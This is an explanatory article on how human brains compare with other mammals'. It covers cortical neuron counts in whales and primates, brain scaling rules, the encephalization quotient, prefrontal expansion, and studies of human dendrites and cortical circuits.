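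On balance, the lower minke figure is more credible. The team sampled every part of a hemisphere, and the result matched a prediction Kazu and colleagues published 11 years earlier. Stereological results for whales also include an implausible 14.9 billion neurons for the small harbour porpoise, close to the human total. Ridgway and colleagues, who themselves favour high counts for dolphins, report a suspicion that the porpoise figure came from sampling too few cells.

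The new study examined a single whale, which may be unusual, as Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues acknowledge. They note, however, that individual mice of one strain differ by about 50 percent, far less than the fourfold gap between the two minke estimates. Herculano-Houzel, whose theory the higher counts would undermine, is an author of the study and edits the journal that published it, but other editors handled the review.

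More importantly, the team did not count neurons in a toothed whale, the group that includes dolphins. Minke whales are baleen whales, which have evolved separately from toothed whales for about 30 million years. Ridgway and colleagues found that the killer whale's cortex had more densely packed neurons than that of a Cuvier's beaked whale, another toothed whale, even though the killer whale's brain was three times as heavy. Dolphins may therefore have more neurons than a formula based on hoofed mammals predicts.

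The blog Darwinian Conservatism (2026) gives a higher but unconfirmed count of 11.8 billion cortical neurons for the short-finned pilot whale, which it attributes to a 2018 work by Avelino-de-Souza. The 2025 paper lists no count for that species and predicts 3.0 billion, which is about four times too low if the blog's figure is right.

In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues dispute Herculano-Houzel's use of neuron estimates to infer how dinosaurs such as *Tyrannosaurus rex* thought. They had earlier argued that whales have more cortical neurons than humans without being cleverer. They withdrew that argument after the minke whale count appeared, but they still think that the number of neurons is only one of many factors in cognition.

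### Could counting errors change the ranking?

An error that affects every species equally doesn't change their order. If the antibody missed a tenth of the neurons in every brain, humans would still have about 2.5 times as many as chimpanzees. Goriely hopes that this protects comparisons between species, but warns that they also depend on very small samples.

Errors that affect only one species are more serious. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues mention that the raccoon has about twice as many cortical neurons as expected for its size, while the brown bear has about a quarter of the expected number. A figure inferred for a species whose neurons nobody has counted could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more.

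Several positions in the ranking are uncertain for this reason. Chimpanzees and elephants are close enough that their order could reverse, especially if the older elephant estimate is more accurate. The minke whale and the baboon differ by only 10 percent, and the order of gorillas and orangutans depends entirely on inference.

We can be more confident that humans have more cortical neurons than other land mammals. Even if the average human cortex has only 12 billion neurons, the low end of the range from Goriely's intervals, that is still more than the highest estimate for gorillas. The size of the lead is less certain. Humans could have anywhere from slightly more neurons to more than twice as many.

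Dolphins, which include pilot whales and killer whales, are the only mammals that might plausibly have more cortical neurons than humans. If stereology overcounted the pilot whale's neurons by a factor of four, as it did the minke whale's, pilot whales would have about 9 billion, roughly as many as gorillas. The same correction would give killer whales about 11 billion, close to the bottom of the human range. Humans would probably still have the most, but by a smaller margin than the predictions of 3 to 5 billion suggest.

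Researchers could settle much of this by counting the neurons in one hemisphere of a dolphin's brain with the isotropic fractionator and sampling the other thoroughly with stereology. A test on the minke whale would be quicker, because the team kept the left half of its brain for study in slices.

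## Is the human cortex a scaled-up primate cortex?

Herculano-Houzel has argued since 2009 that the human cortex, even if it has more neurons than any other land mammal's, has only as many as any primate cortex of its size would have. The evidence supports part of her argument, because humans, like other primates, fit far more neurons into each gram of cortex than a whale or a cow would at the same brain size. But the human cortex has about a third fewer neurons than the scaling rule for primates predicts, and the human brain is more than three times as large as a model of primate evolution predicts for a human-sized body. Anatomists also disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex grew more than the rest.

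### Why neurons thin out in larger brains

A neuron in a large brain usually takes up more room than one in a small brain. Its axon has to reach farther, and must also be thicker or have more insulation for its signals to arrive on time. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, note that these changes lower the density of neurons. Because the density of other brain cells is roughly the same in small and large mammals, a lower neuron density mostly means that the average neuron, including its dendrites and axon, is larger.

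Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report that in mammals other than primates, neuron density in the cortex varies with the number of cortical neurons raised to the power −0.555, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons has 28 percent of the density (10^−0.555 = 0.28). Primate cortex mostly kept its density as it grew, but it did not become denser as primates evolved.

The scaling exponent relating mass to the number of neurons measures the difference. With an exponent of 1, ten times the neurons would need exactly ten times the tissue. The table gives the exponents that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report and the increase in mass that each implies.

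| Tissue | Exponent | Mass needed for ten times the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, primates | 1.130 | 13.5 times |
| Whole brain, other mammals | 1.291 | 19.5 times |
| Cortex, primates | 1.087 | 12 times |
| Cortex, other mammals | 1.576 | 38 times |
| Cortex, hoofed mammals only | 1.769 | 59 times |

Primates need less brain mass than other mammals for the same number of neurons. This difference is much larger for the cortex than for the whole brain, and it grows with size. A cortex with 100 times as many neurons has about 150 times the mass in primates and about 1,400 times the mass in other mammals.

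The capuchin monkey has a smaller brain than the capybara, a giant rodent (52 grams versus 75), but more cortical neurons (1.1 billion versus 0.3 billion), according to Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009). She also calculated that a rodent with as many brain neurons as a human would need a 35-kilogram brain, almost four times the mass of the largest known whale brain.

The reason primate neurons stay small is less clear, but wiring may be part of it. If a cortex had ten times as many neurons, and each remained as likely to send an axon to a distant area, it would have ten times as many long axons. Each would also be about 2.2 times as long, because length grows with the cube root of volume. The tissue would then have to grow about 22-fold, so its volume would scale with the number of neurons to the power of 4/3.

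Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) estimates that, in primates, the number of cortical neurons with axons in the white matter grows as the total number of cortical neurons to the power 0.841, and the average length of those axons grows as that total to the power 0.242. A cortex with ten times the neurons would then have only 6.9 times as many of these axons, and they would be about 1.7 times as long on average. If this is right, a large primate cortex saves space by connecting a larger share of its neurons only to nearby ones.

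### Applying the rules to a human brain

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also give formulas that predict the number of cortical neurons, N, from the mass of the whole brain in grams, M:

- primates: N = e^17.125 × M^0.933
- whales and hoofed mammals: N = e^17.052 × M^0.600

The constants in the two formulas are almost equal. They correspond to about 27 million cortical neurons in a 1-gram brain for primates and 25 million for whales and hoofed mammals, so nearly all the difference comes from the exponents. For a human brain of 1,460 grams, M^0.933 is about 896 and M^0.600 is about 79, so the primate formula predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons and the other formula predicts 2 billion.

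The human cortex has 16.3 billion neurons, eight times as many as a whale or hoofed mammal would have with a brain of the same size, so humans belong with the primates. But the primate formula predicts 50% more neurons than humans have, though it is more accurate for smaller primates.

| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Predicted cortical neurons (billions) | Counted (billions) | Predicted ÷ counted |
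|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Baboon | 152 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 8.2 | 6–7 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Human | 1,460 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 1.5 |

The error is largest for the two species with the largest brains. Humans have 9.6 times the brain mass of a baboon but only 5.6 times the cortical neurons. This gives an exponent of about 0.76, roughly halfway between the 0.933 for primates and the 0.600 for whales and hoofed mammals. An exponent from two species is rough, and the chimpanzee count may be partly an extrapolation. Still, uncertainty about the human average probably doesn't explain the gap, since 19 billion, the top of the range that follows from Goriely's intervals, is well below 24.5 billion.

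The shortfall was already apparent in 2009, when Herculano-Houzel used an earlier rule, fitted without human data, to predict the number of neurons in a 1.5-kilogram primate brain. The rule predicted 93 billion neurons for the whole brain, close to the 86 billion her group had counted, and she called the human brain "linearly scaled-up". For the cortex, it predicted 25 billion against a count of 16 billion, which she described as slightly below expectations. The cerebellum had about 8 billion more neurons than predicted, so the prediction was closer for the whole brain than for the cortex.

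The human cortex was also lighter than predicted, at 1,233 grams instead of 1,412. The lower mass accounts for only about a third of the missing neurons. The rest of the shortfall comes from the cortex having about a third more tissue per neuron than the rule predicts.

"Linearly scaled-up" is therefore a fair description of the whole human brain but a poor one of the cortex. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues still describe 16 billion neurons as the number expected for a primate cortex of human mass. A 1.5-fold error looks small on a graph of species whose neuron numbers differ more than a thousandfold, but it is large compared with the roughly 2.5-fold difference between humans and chimpanzees. A scaling rule with errors that large cannot show that nothing unusual happened to the cortex after the two lineages split.

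The extra tissue may itself matter, because it could contain longer dendrites and more synapses. That would fit the wide spacing of neurons that Semendeferi and colleagues found in the human frontal pole. But these masses include the white matter beneath the cortex, so some of the extra tissue could be long axons and their insulation.

### The encephalization quotient

Before researchers had counted neurons in many species, the most popular measure of human distinctiveness was the encephalization quotient, which compares brain mass with body mass. The psychologist Harry Jerison set it out in 1973. His formula for a mammal's expected brain mass, with both masses in grams, is 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3).

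For a person weighing 65 kilograms, the expected brain mass is 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3), or about 194 grams. A human brain of 1,350 grams is about 7 times as heavy, so the encephalization quotient is about 7. The usual reasoning is that a body of a given size needs a certain amount of brain to run it, and any brain tissue beyond that is available for flexible behaviour.

The encephalization quotient, the ratio of an animal's brain size to the size expected for its body, depends heavily on the species used for comparison. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, a 2022 review, gives humans a quotient of 7 against other mammals and 3 against other primates. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues' equations for non-primates predict a 118-gram brain in a 65-kilogram animal (78 grams of cortex, 16 of cerebellum and 24 for the rest), which would give humans a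 quotient of 11. Using a small sample of monkeys and other primates, Herculano-Houzel's group found that the human brain was only 10 percent larger than expected, a quotient of 1.1.

The quotient also doesn't show how much extra brain tissue an animal has. Suppose one species is expected to have a 50-gram brain and actually has a 100-gram one, while another is expected to have 500 grams and has 1,000. Both have a quotient of 2, but the second species has ten times as much extra tissue. A capuchin can therefore have a higher quotient than a chimpanzee but far less extra brain tissue.

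Another weakness is that the quotient doesn't account for differences in neuron density between species. A gram of capuchin cortex, for example, has far more neurons than a gram of capybara cortex. The quotient also depends on body mass, so if a lineage of apes doubled its body mass and kept the same brain, its quotient would fall by more than a third, even if the animals' abilities stayed the same.

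### Is the human brain large for its body?

Body size remains relevant despite the weaknesses of the quotient. Caspar and colleagues found that body mass explains 78 to 82 percent of the variation in the number of cortical neurons across mammals and about 90 percent across primates, and that humans have about as many neurons as expected for a primate of their body mass. They conclude that part of the neuron count probably reflects the demands of a larger body, although those demands seem to differ from group to group. Herculano-Houzel, however, considers body mass a poor guide to the number of neurons.

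Body mass can explain most of the variation in neuron number among species and still leave large exceptions. If a typical species differs from the average by a factor of about six, and body mass explains 80 percent of that variation on a logarithmic scale, a typical species will still differ from the number predicted by its body mass by a factor of about 2.3. That is nearly as large as the difference in neuron number between humans and chimpanzees. A human neuron count close to the prediction therefore doesn't rule out a change in the human lineage big enough to matter.

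The equation that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give for non-primates predicts about 0.46 billion cortical neurons for a mammal of 65 kilograms. Humans have 35 times as many. An ape of that body mass with a chimpanzee's 6.5 billion would have 14 times as many as the equation predicts, so most of the human advantage over other mammals of similar size comes from being an ape. The remaining factor of about 2.5 is the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

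Miller and colleagues examined this remaining difference with a method that accounts for the primate family tree. Chimpanzees and gorillas resemble each other partly because they inherited the same traits, so treating them as independent data points can distort a scaling rule. The team used brain volumes and female body masses from more than 200 living primate species and several extinct relatives of humans. They fitted the model without humans and their extinct relatives, then used it to predict the brain volume of a primate with a human's body mass and place in the family tree.

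The average predicted brain volume for humans was 438 millilitres, but the actual volume was 1,478 millilitres, about 3.4 times as large. Neanderthal brains were about three times as large as predicted, and even *Australopithecus afarensis*, a small-brained relative that lived more than 3 million years ago, exceeded its prediction by 59 percent. When Miller and colleagues ignored body mass, humans no longer stood out statistically, because absolute brain size varies so much among primates.

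This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the human brain is only 10 percent larger than expected. Miller and colleagues attribute the older result partly to ignoring how closely the species are related. They add that the analysis included humans, and an extreme species pulls the fitted line toward itself. The small sample behind the 10 percent figure also contained no great apes, so it compared humans with a line drawn through much smaller primates. Miller and colleagues' model gives the most weight to close relatives and predicts a human brain about the size of a great ape's.

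Herculano-Houzel accepts that great apes don't fit her line. In her 2013 chapter, she suggests that they, not humans, are the exceptions, because gorillas and orangutans evolved very large bodies without a matching increase in brain size. On this view, the human brain is "remarkable, yet not extraordinary", and its size seems unusual only in comparison with these apes.

She attributes the difference to the energy that neurons need. A brain's energy use is proportional to its number of neurons, at about 6 kilocalories a day per billion, or 516 kilocalories for a human brain. An ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain would have needed another 360 kilocalories a day to support 60 billion more neurons. Great apes already spend much of the day eating, so she argues that their lineages could support a large body or a large brain but not both. Cooking, which makes food quicker to eat and increases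 the energy it yields, may have allowed human ancestors to support more neurons.

Fossil evidence supports Miller and colleagues on one point. They report the same female body mass, 57 kilograms, for *Homo erectus* and modern humans, but average brain volumes of 969 and 1,478 millilitres. The brain grew by half while the body stayed the same size, so the oversized bodies of gorillas cannot explain that part of the increase. However, body masses for extinct species are uncertain, and the figure for *Homo erectus* comes from only four specimens.

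The increase in brain size also sped up. Miller and colleagues found that a model with accelerating change fitted the human lineage better than one with a constant rate, and that adding a steady trend toward larger brains improved the fit only slightly more. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, also found faster growth in more recent lineages, and found that most of the increase happened gradually within species instead of in jumps from one species to the next.

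These findings are compatible with much of Herculano-Houzel's account. She asks how many neurons a primate brain of a given mass contains, while Miller and colleagues ask how large a brain a primate of a given body mass has. A lineage can evolve a brain that is exceptionally large for its body mass but made of roughly the same tissue as its relatives' brains.

### Did the prefrontal cortex grow more than the rest?

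A larger cortex might work differently if evolution enlarged some regions more than others, but at the coarsest level this doesn't seem to have happened in humans. Miller and colleagues found that the human neocortex is about as large as expected for the size of the rest of the brain, excluding the cerebellum. The only general increase they detected in the neocortex's relative size came early in primate evolution, in the common ancestor of tarsiers, monkeys and apes. Apes later evolved a relatively larger cerebellum. One set of measurements in Herculano-Houzel's 2013 chapter puts the cortex at 75.5 percent of the brain in humans, 73.0 percent in chimpanzees and 74.5 percent in horses.

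The dispute is more intense over the prefrontal cortex because of its role in planning and reasoning. The anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated in the early twentieth century that it covers 29 percent of the cortical surface in humans, 17 percent in chimpanzees and 11.5 percent in rhesus monkeys. *The prefrontal cortex*, a 2023 review that cites these figures, calls this enlargement the most striking difference between the human prefrontal cortex and that of other primates.

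Mariana Gabi and colleagues, working with Herculano-Houzel, counted neurons and reported in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) that the prefrontal region has about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. The volumes of its grey and white matter also matched those expected from its number of cells. They concluded that the absolute number of prefrontal neurons sets humans apart. Eight percent of the 16.3 billion neurons in the human cortex is about 1.3 billion, compared with 0.14 billion prefrontal neurons in a rhesus monkey.

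Researchers disagree partly because they draw the border of the prefrontal cortex in different places. Ribeiro and colleagues counted all the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of axons that joins the two hemispheres, and found 7.6 percent of human cortical neurons there. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, cites a study that also counted the premotor and supplementary motor areas, which help prepare movements. By that definition, the prefrontal cortex has 85 percent of the neurons in the frontal lobe, which has 34 percent of all cortical neurons. The prefrontal cortex therefore has about 29 percent of all cortical neurons, nearly four times the other estimate.

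Landmarks such as the corpus callosum are easy to find in any brain, but they don't follow the boundaries between cortical areas. In 2018, Chad Donahue and colleagues tested the corpus callosum as a marker of the prefrontal border, using brain scans of humans, chimpanzees and macaques. Compared with borders drawn from maps of cell structure and function, it missed much of the prefrontal cortex, especially in humans. With the mapped borders, the prefrontal share of cortical grey matter was up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaques and 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees. The prefrontal share of white matter was 2.4 times as large as in macaques and 1.7 times as large as in chimpanzees.

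This weakens Gabi and colleagues' case for a constant share, because a border that leaves out more of the human prefrontal cortex than of the monkey's would hide an expansion. Ribeiro and colleagues also report that the frontal association areas in mice contain about 8 percent of cortical neurons. If mice and humans have the same share, the share is a poor guide to the ability to plan or reason. But this fits Gabi and colleagues' view that the absolute number of neurons matters more.

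A region's share of cortical neurons can also differ from its share of cortical volume. The prefrontal region in Ribeiro and colleagues' study had 10.0 percent of the mass of cortical grey matter but only 7.6 percent of the neurons, because neurons are sparser at the front of the cortex. Donahue and colleagues measured the amount of tissue, so their result doesn't show that humans have a larger share of neurons in the prefrontal cortex.

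### What counts as more than expected

Researchers who agree on the border of the prefrontal cortex can still disagree about what to compare it with. In *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans* (2017), Jeroen Smaers and colleagues compared it with the primary visual cortex and the frontal motor areas. In most primates, these regions grew together, but in great apes the prefrontal cortex grew considerably more than the others, and the difference was greatest in humans.

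Robert Barton and Chris Venditti reached the opposite conclusion in 2013. They analysed five datasets on the frontal lobes and some of their parts, and found that these regions were about as large in humans as expected from the size of other brain structures. Their relative size also changed at an unremarkable rate on the evolutionary branch leading to humans. Barton and Venditti accepted that frontal regions make up a larger proportion of the human brain, but argued that this normally happens as primate brains get larger.

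A larger prefrontal share can follow from an ordinary scaling rule. Suppose that in every primate the prefrontal cortex grows in proportion to the rest of the cortex raised to the power 1.2. If an ape has 12 units of prefrontal cortex and 100 units of other cortex, its prefrontal share is 10.7 percent. If the other cortex triples, the prefrontal cortex grows to about 45 units (12 × 3^1.2) and its share rises to 13 percent. The share is then 1.2 times as large, which happens to equal the grey matter difference that Donahue and colleagues found between humans and chimpanzees.

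| Researchers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brodmann | Share of cortical surface | Largest in humans |
| Gabi and colleagues | Share of cortical neurons | About the same in humans and other primates |
| Barton and Venditti | Frontal regions against other brain structures | As expected in humans |
| Smaers and colleagues | Prefrontal cortex against visual and motor areas | Larger than expected in great apes, most of all in humans |
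| Donahue and colleagues | Share of cortical grey and white matter | Larger in humans, especially in white matter |

The choice of baseline also affects Smaers and colleagues' result. Sensory and motor areas have changed relatively little in primates, so almost any other region will seem to have expanded in comparison. *A Brain for Speech*, a 2018 review, concludes that the prefrontal cortex grew together with association areas in the parietal and temporal lobes, at the top and side of the brain. The growth of the prefrontal cortex looks ordinary when compared with the growth of those areas.

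Humans probably have a somewhat larger proportion of prefrontal tissue than chimpanzees, and much or all of that difference could follow from having a larger cortex. The larger proportion also adds fewer prefrontal neurons than the larger total number of cortical neurons does. For example, if humans have 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees and the prefrontal share of neurons is 1.2 times as large, humans have 3 times as many prefrontal neurons.

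### Association cortex and its long-range connections

The difference is clearer in the association areas as a group than in the prefrontal cortex alone. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that Broca's area and the front part of the insula, a region folded inside the side of the brain, are six times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while the primary motor, touch and visual areas are similar in size in the two species. In Wallace and colleagues' measurements, the primary visual area was about 1.5 times as large in humans, which is still far less than sixfold. Most of the additional human cortex therefore does not deal directly with the senses or movement.

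More association cortex could help people combine information from different sources, provided that its areas are well connected, which is harder to maintain in a larger cortex. If the scaling exponent of 0.841 for long-range axons in Herculano-Houzel's chapter holds for apes, a cortex with 2.5 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's should have about 14 percent fewer long-range axons per neuron. Changeux and colleagues likewise expect larger brains to have sparser connections and to divide into more separate modules, with most connections inside them.

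Changeux and colleagues hypothesize that as the cortex grew during human evolution, long-range connections within the global neuronal workspace became stronger, although connections became sparser overall. The workspace is a proposed network of neurons with long axons that makes information in one part of the cortex available to many others.

Dirk Jan Ardesch and colleagues (2019) tested for such a difference by comparing the white matter of humans and chimpanzees. They used diffusion imaging, which infers the paths of axon bundles from the way water moves along them. In the human network, more of the shortest routes between other areas passed through connections between association areas than in the chimpanzee network. The connections that appeared only in humans mainly linked association areas in the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes, and some belonged to pathways that people use for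 language.

This is the best evidence here that human evolution did more than enlarge a primate cortex, because enlargement alone should make long-range links sparser. But the two findings can both be true. A brain can have fewer long axons per neuron and still devote more of them to association areas, because those areas make up more of the cortex.

Both kinds of evidence are also indirect. Diffusion imaging can miss thin bundles, so a connection that seems absent in chimpanzees may only be weaker there, and the scans don't show which way signals travel. The scaling estimate depends on an inference that axons are about equally thick in small and large primate brains. If human axons are thicker than those of other primates, the estimate will be wrong for humans.

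## Are human neurons and their connections different?

Each neuron in the human cortex has more tissue around it than the primate scaling rule predicts, and longer dendrites could fill some of that space. Human pyramidal cells have longer dendrites than those of mice and rats. They also differ in their electrical behavior and connections, and take far longer to mature. But few of the studies behind these findings include apes, so it is often unclear whether a difference arose in humans or in an earlier ancestor.

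Most of the electrical evidence comes from apparently healthy cortex that surgeons had to take out while removing a tumour or the source of a patient's seizures. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers cut this tissue into living slices about 0.4 millimetres thick. The researchers then seal the tip of a fine glass tube onto a single neuron to measure its voltage or pass current into it, a technique called patch clamping.

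### How dendrites combine inputs

When a synapse excites a dendrite, charged atoms called ions flow in through channels in the cell's membrane and raise the voltage there. The change spreads toward the cell body but shrinks on the way, partly because ions leak out through other channels. If enough signals arrive together, the voltage near the start of the axon crosses a threshold and the cell fires.

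Some dendrites can produce their own electrical spikes, so several inputs arriving together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Local processors*, a 2026 review, explains how this finding changed the earlier view that dendrites did little more than add up their inputs, with distant synapses counting for less.

Suppose a branch produces a spike when four of its synapses are active at once. Two active synapses on each of two branches won't trigger a spike, even though the total input is the same. Each branch then works a little like a separate small neuron, and the cell can respond to particular combinations of inputs.

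More branches, or branches better insulated from one another, could therefore let one cell detect more combinations. But a signal from a well-insulated branch may be too weak when it reaches the cell body to affect whether the cell fires.

### Longer dendrites in layer 5

For *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons* (2018), Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues recorded from layer 5 pyramidal cells in human temporal cortex and in the matching region of rats, with some electrodes 1.8 millimetres from the cell body.

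In both rat and human dendrites, a steady voltage change halved over about 0.45 millimetres on its way to the cell body. But human dendrites are much longer. At that rate, a signal that starts on an outer part of a rat's dendrite, 0.5 millimetres from the cell body, would arrive with about 46 percent of its strength. One that starts 1.4 millimetres away in a human dendrite would arrive with about 12 percent.

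Dendritic spikes did not make up for the loss. In rats, a dendritic spike typically set off a burst of firing at the cell body. Human dendritic spikes were shorter and weaker, and could fade before they reached the cell body. Most rat cells also fired in bursts when the team stimulated the cell body directly, but few human cells did.

The team then tested whether the greater separation between dendrite and cell body could explain these differences. When they used an electrode to stop the cell bodies of rat neurons from firing, the spikes in the dendrites became as short and weak as human ones. When they held the voltage of the dendrite steady, the cell body stopped firing in bursts. Rat neurons therefore behaved much like human ones when the dendrite and cell body had less influence on each other.

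A computer model supported the same explanation. It reproduced the human recordings when the team stretched a modeled rat dendrite and spread the same number of ion channels over the greater length, but not when they added channels to keep the density constant. To check this, they pulled small patches of membrane off real dendrites. The current through HCN channels, one kind of ion channel, was about a third as large in human patches as in rat patches, although the human patches came from only two patients.

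Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues conclude that human layer 5 neurons are approximately stretched rat neurons. They suggest that the isolated outer branches could do more calculations of their own, but leave open whether the isolation helps or is a problem that other signals in a living brain have to correct.

### Ion channels in ten species

A follow-up study by the same laboratory found that other mammals with large neurons do not have sparse ion channels, which suggests that stretching is not the usual result of having bigger neurons. MIT News' *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals* reports that the team recorded from layer 5 pyramidal cells in ten species, including shrews, mice, rabbits, ferrets, marmosets, macaques and humans.

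In the nine non-human species, larger neurons had more densely packed channels. But fewer large neurons fit into a given volume of cortex, so all nine species had about the same number of channels per cubic millimetre. Human neurons had far fewer channels than expected for their size.

Open channels increase a cell's energy use because the cell has to pump ions back across its membrane. Mark Harnett, who led the study, suggests that humans save energy this way and use it for more complicated synapses or faster firing. The team had not measured where any saved energy goes.

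This is better evidence of a change in human neurons than the comparison with rats alone, because it shows that humans depart from what size predicts. But the closest relative of humans in the sample was the macaque, so the low density could be common to all great apes. The human tissue also came from people with epilepsy. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no link between patients' medical history and the shape of their dendrites, but an effect on ion channels remains possible.

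### Calcium spikes in the upper layers

In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) studied the upper layers in tissue from patients with epilepsy or tumours. They placed one electrode on the cell body and another on the dendrite. A steady current into the dendrite produced a train of spikes there in 27 of 39 cells and a single spike in the other 12. A calcium channel blocker abolished the spikes, but a sodium channel blocker did not.

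These calcium spikes were largest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them, and they got smaller as it increased. Most spikes reach full size once the input passes a threshold and don't shrink when it gets stronger. In one neuron, currents of 260 and 275 picoamps into the dendrite made the cell body fire, while smaller and larger currents did not. At the average rate of decline in 12 dendrites, a current twice the threshold would produce a spike about 8 percent of full size.

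To work out what such a dendrite could do, the team gave a computer model of a neuron two groups of 25 excitatory synapses, X and Y. Activating either group alone triggered a large calcium spike, but activating both together weakened it. The dendrite therefore responded to X or Y but not to both, an operation called exclusive or (XOR).

A unit that adds its inputs and compares the total with a threshold can't compute XOR, which requires responding to X or Y alone but not to both, because if either input is enough by itself, the two together are more than enough. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* recounts that early artificial neural networks could not compute XOR until researchers added another layer of units between input and output.

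*Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, a 2026 modelling paper, supports part of the idea. Without calcium channels, activating more synapses raised the model dendrite's voltage until it levelled off. With the channels, the response no longer rose steadily with the input.

However, a small network of ordinary neurons can also compute XOR. A single cell that does so might reduce the number of neurons needed, but it would not give humans an operation that other brains lack. In 20 of 37 cells, the calcium spikes also stayed in the dendrite and did not make the cell body fire.

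It is also uncertain whether the spikes are special to humans. Matthew Larkum, who led the recordings, says in ECN Berlin's account that researchers know almost nothing about these dendrites in other species. The activity could be unusually complex in humans, unusually simple in rodents, or something in between.

Other recordings from the same layers suggest that human and rodent neurons are more alike. *High-fidelity dendritic sodium spike generation in human layer 2/3 neocortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) reports that both human and rat dendrites produce sodium-channel-dependent spikes across a wide range of input strengths. On this account, human neurons use the same mechanism as rat neurons but have larger, more branched dendrites. In *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation in human layer 2/3*, Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) found that spikes dependent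 on the NMDA receptor, which responds to the neurotransmitter glutamate, were harder to trigger in human cells than in rodent cells because human dendrites are wider.

Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, point out that the early studies disagree about whether human dendrites are more or less excitable than rodent ones, and recommend comparing species directly, using identical methods. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* offers one way to reconcile the results: the layers changed in opposite directions, so that distant branches would communicate better with the cell body in the upper layers and worse in layer 5.

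### Does dendrite shape make human networks more complex?

Dendrites also affect which neurons can connect. In *Of mice and men*, Lida Kanari and colleagues collected measurements of mouse and human temporal cortex and built computer models of layers 2 and 3. The table shows some of the differences between the species that they based the models on.

| Measurement | Human | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per cubic millimetre | 25,700 | 137,600 |
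| Average distance to the nearest neuron (micrometres) | 19 | 11 |
| Total dendrite length of an upper-layer pyramidal cell (millimetres) | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Synapses per cubic millimetre (billions) | 1.18 | 2.66 |
| Synapses per micrometre of dendrite | 0.88 | 2.15 |

It is unclear from these numbers how many more synapses a human neuron has than a mouse neuron. Dividing the number of synapses in a cubic millimetre by the number of neurons gives about 46,000 per neuron in humans and 19,000 in mice. Multiplying dendrite length by synapses per micrometre gives only about 10,000 in humans and 12,000 in mice.

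Cutting tissue into slices removes some of a cell's branches. This probably affects large human cells most and makes estimates from slices too low for them. Eichler and colleagues cite model-based estimates of 20,000 to 30,000 synapses for a human upper-layer pyramidal cell and about 10,000 for a rodent's. Human cells therefore probably receive more inputs than mouse cells, but how many more is uncertain.

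To build the network models, Kanari and colleagues filled two cylinders of the same radius with digital copies of real neurons, at the density found in each species. The human cylinder was taller because human upper layers are thicker. It contained 10,621 pyramidal cells, and the mouse cylinder contained 14,377. The team treated every place where an axon came within 2 micrometres of a dendrite as a possible connection, then removed connections at random until each network had 4 percent of all the connections it could have.

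They then looked for groups of neurons in which every cell connects to every other and the connections run in a consistent direction, from a first cell to a last. The largest groups of pyramidal cells had 13 neurons in the human model and 10 in the mouse model, and the human model had about three times as many groups. This was surprising because the average human pyramidal cell received inputs from fewer other pyramidal cells, 538 compared with 712 in the mouse model.

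To find the cause, the team built a hybrid model with human cell density and human axons but mouse dendrites enlarged to human length. Its pyramidal cells formed about as many groups as those in the mouse model, so longer dendrites were not enough. Human dendrites have more and longer branches about 0.2 to 0.5 millimetres from the cell body. Kanari and colleagues conclude that this shape allows the larger groups to form.

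The result depends on setting the connection density at 4 percent for both species. Suppose any two cells connect with probability p, independently of other connections. Five cells form ten pairs, so the probability that all ten pairs connect is p^10. Halving p makes such a group about 1,000 times rarer. If real human pyramidal cells connect less often than mouse cells, the advantage in the model could shrink or disappear.

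Random removal also ignores any preferences that real neurons have for particular partners. Kanari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks can't be compared directly with measured circuits. The finding is best understood as evidence about the connections that dendrite shape makes possible. The researchers also calculated that cells with more complex dendrites should be able to store more information, but did not test memory in real neurons.

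### Measured circuits

Peng and colleagues (2024) recorded from several upper-layer pyramidal cells at once in human surgical tissue and found that connections mostly ran in one direction, with fewer pairs of cells exciting each other than rodent studies had suggested. This fits the consistent direction of the groups in Kanari's model, but doesn't show that groups of 13 exist.

Loomba and colleagues (2022) used electron microscopes to trace the wiring in small blocks of cortex. By their count, interneurons make up about 30 percent of neurons in human cortex and 12 percent in mouse cortex. Vanderhaeghen and Polleux put the share in rodents at about 20 percent, which would make the difference smaller. Loomba and colleagues found that the additional interneurons mostly expanded the connections among interneurons and did not greatly change the balance of excitation and inhibition that pyramidal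 cells receive.

Some connections from pyramidal cells to interneurons are also much stronger in humans. *Human-Specific Cortical Synaptic Connections and Their Plasticity* (Lourenço and Bacci, 2017) reviews work on fast-spiking interneurons, which help to synchronise pyramidal cells. A single spike in one human pyramidal cell can make such an interneuron fire, and this can set off a chain of activity across the local network. Researchers had not found connections this strong in other species. The connections are so strong because each human synapse can release several packets of neurotransmitter at once.

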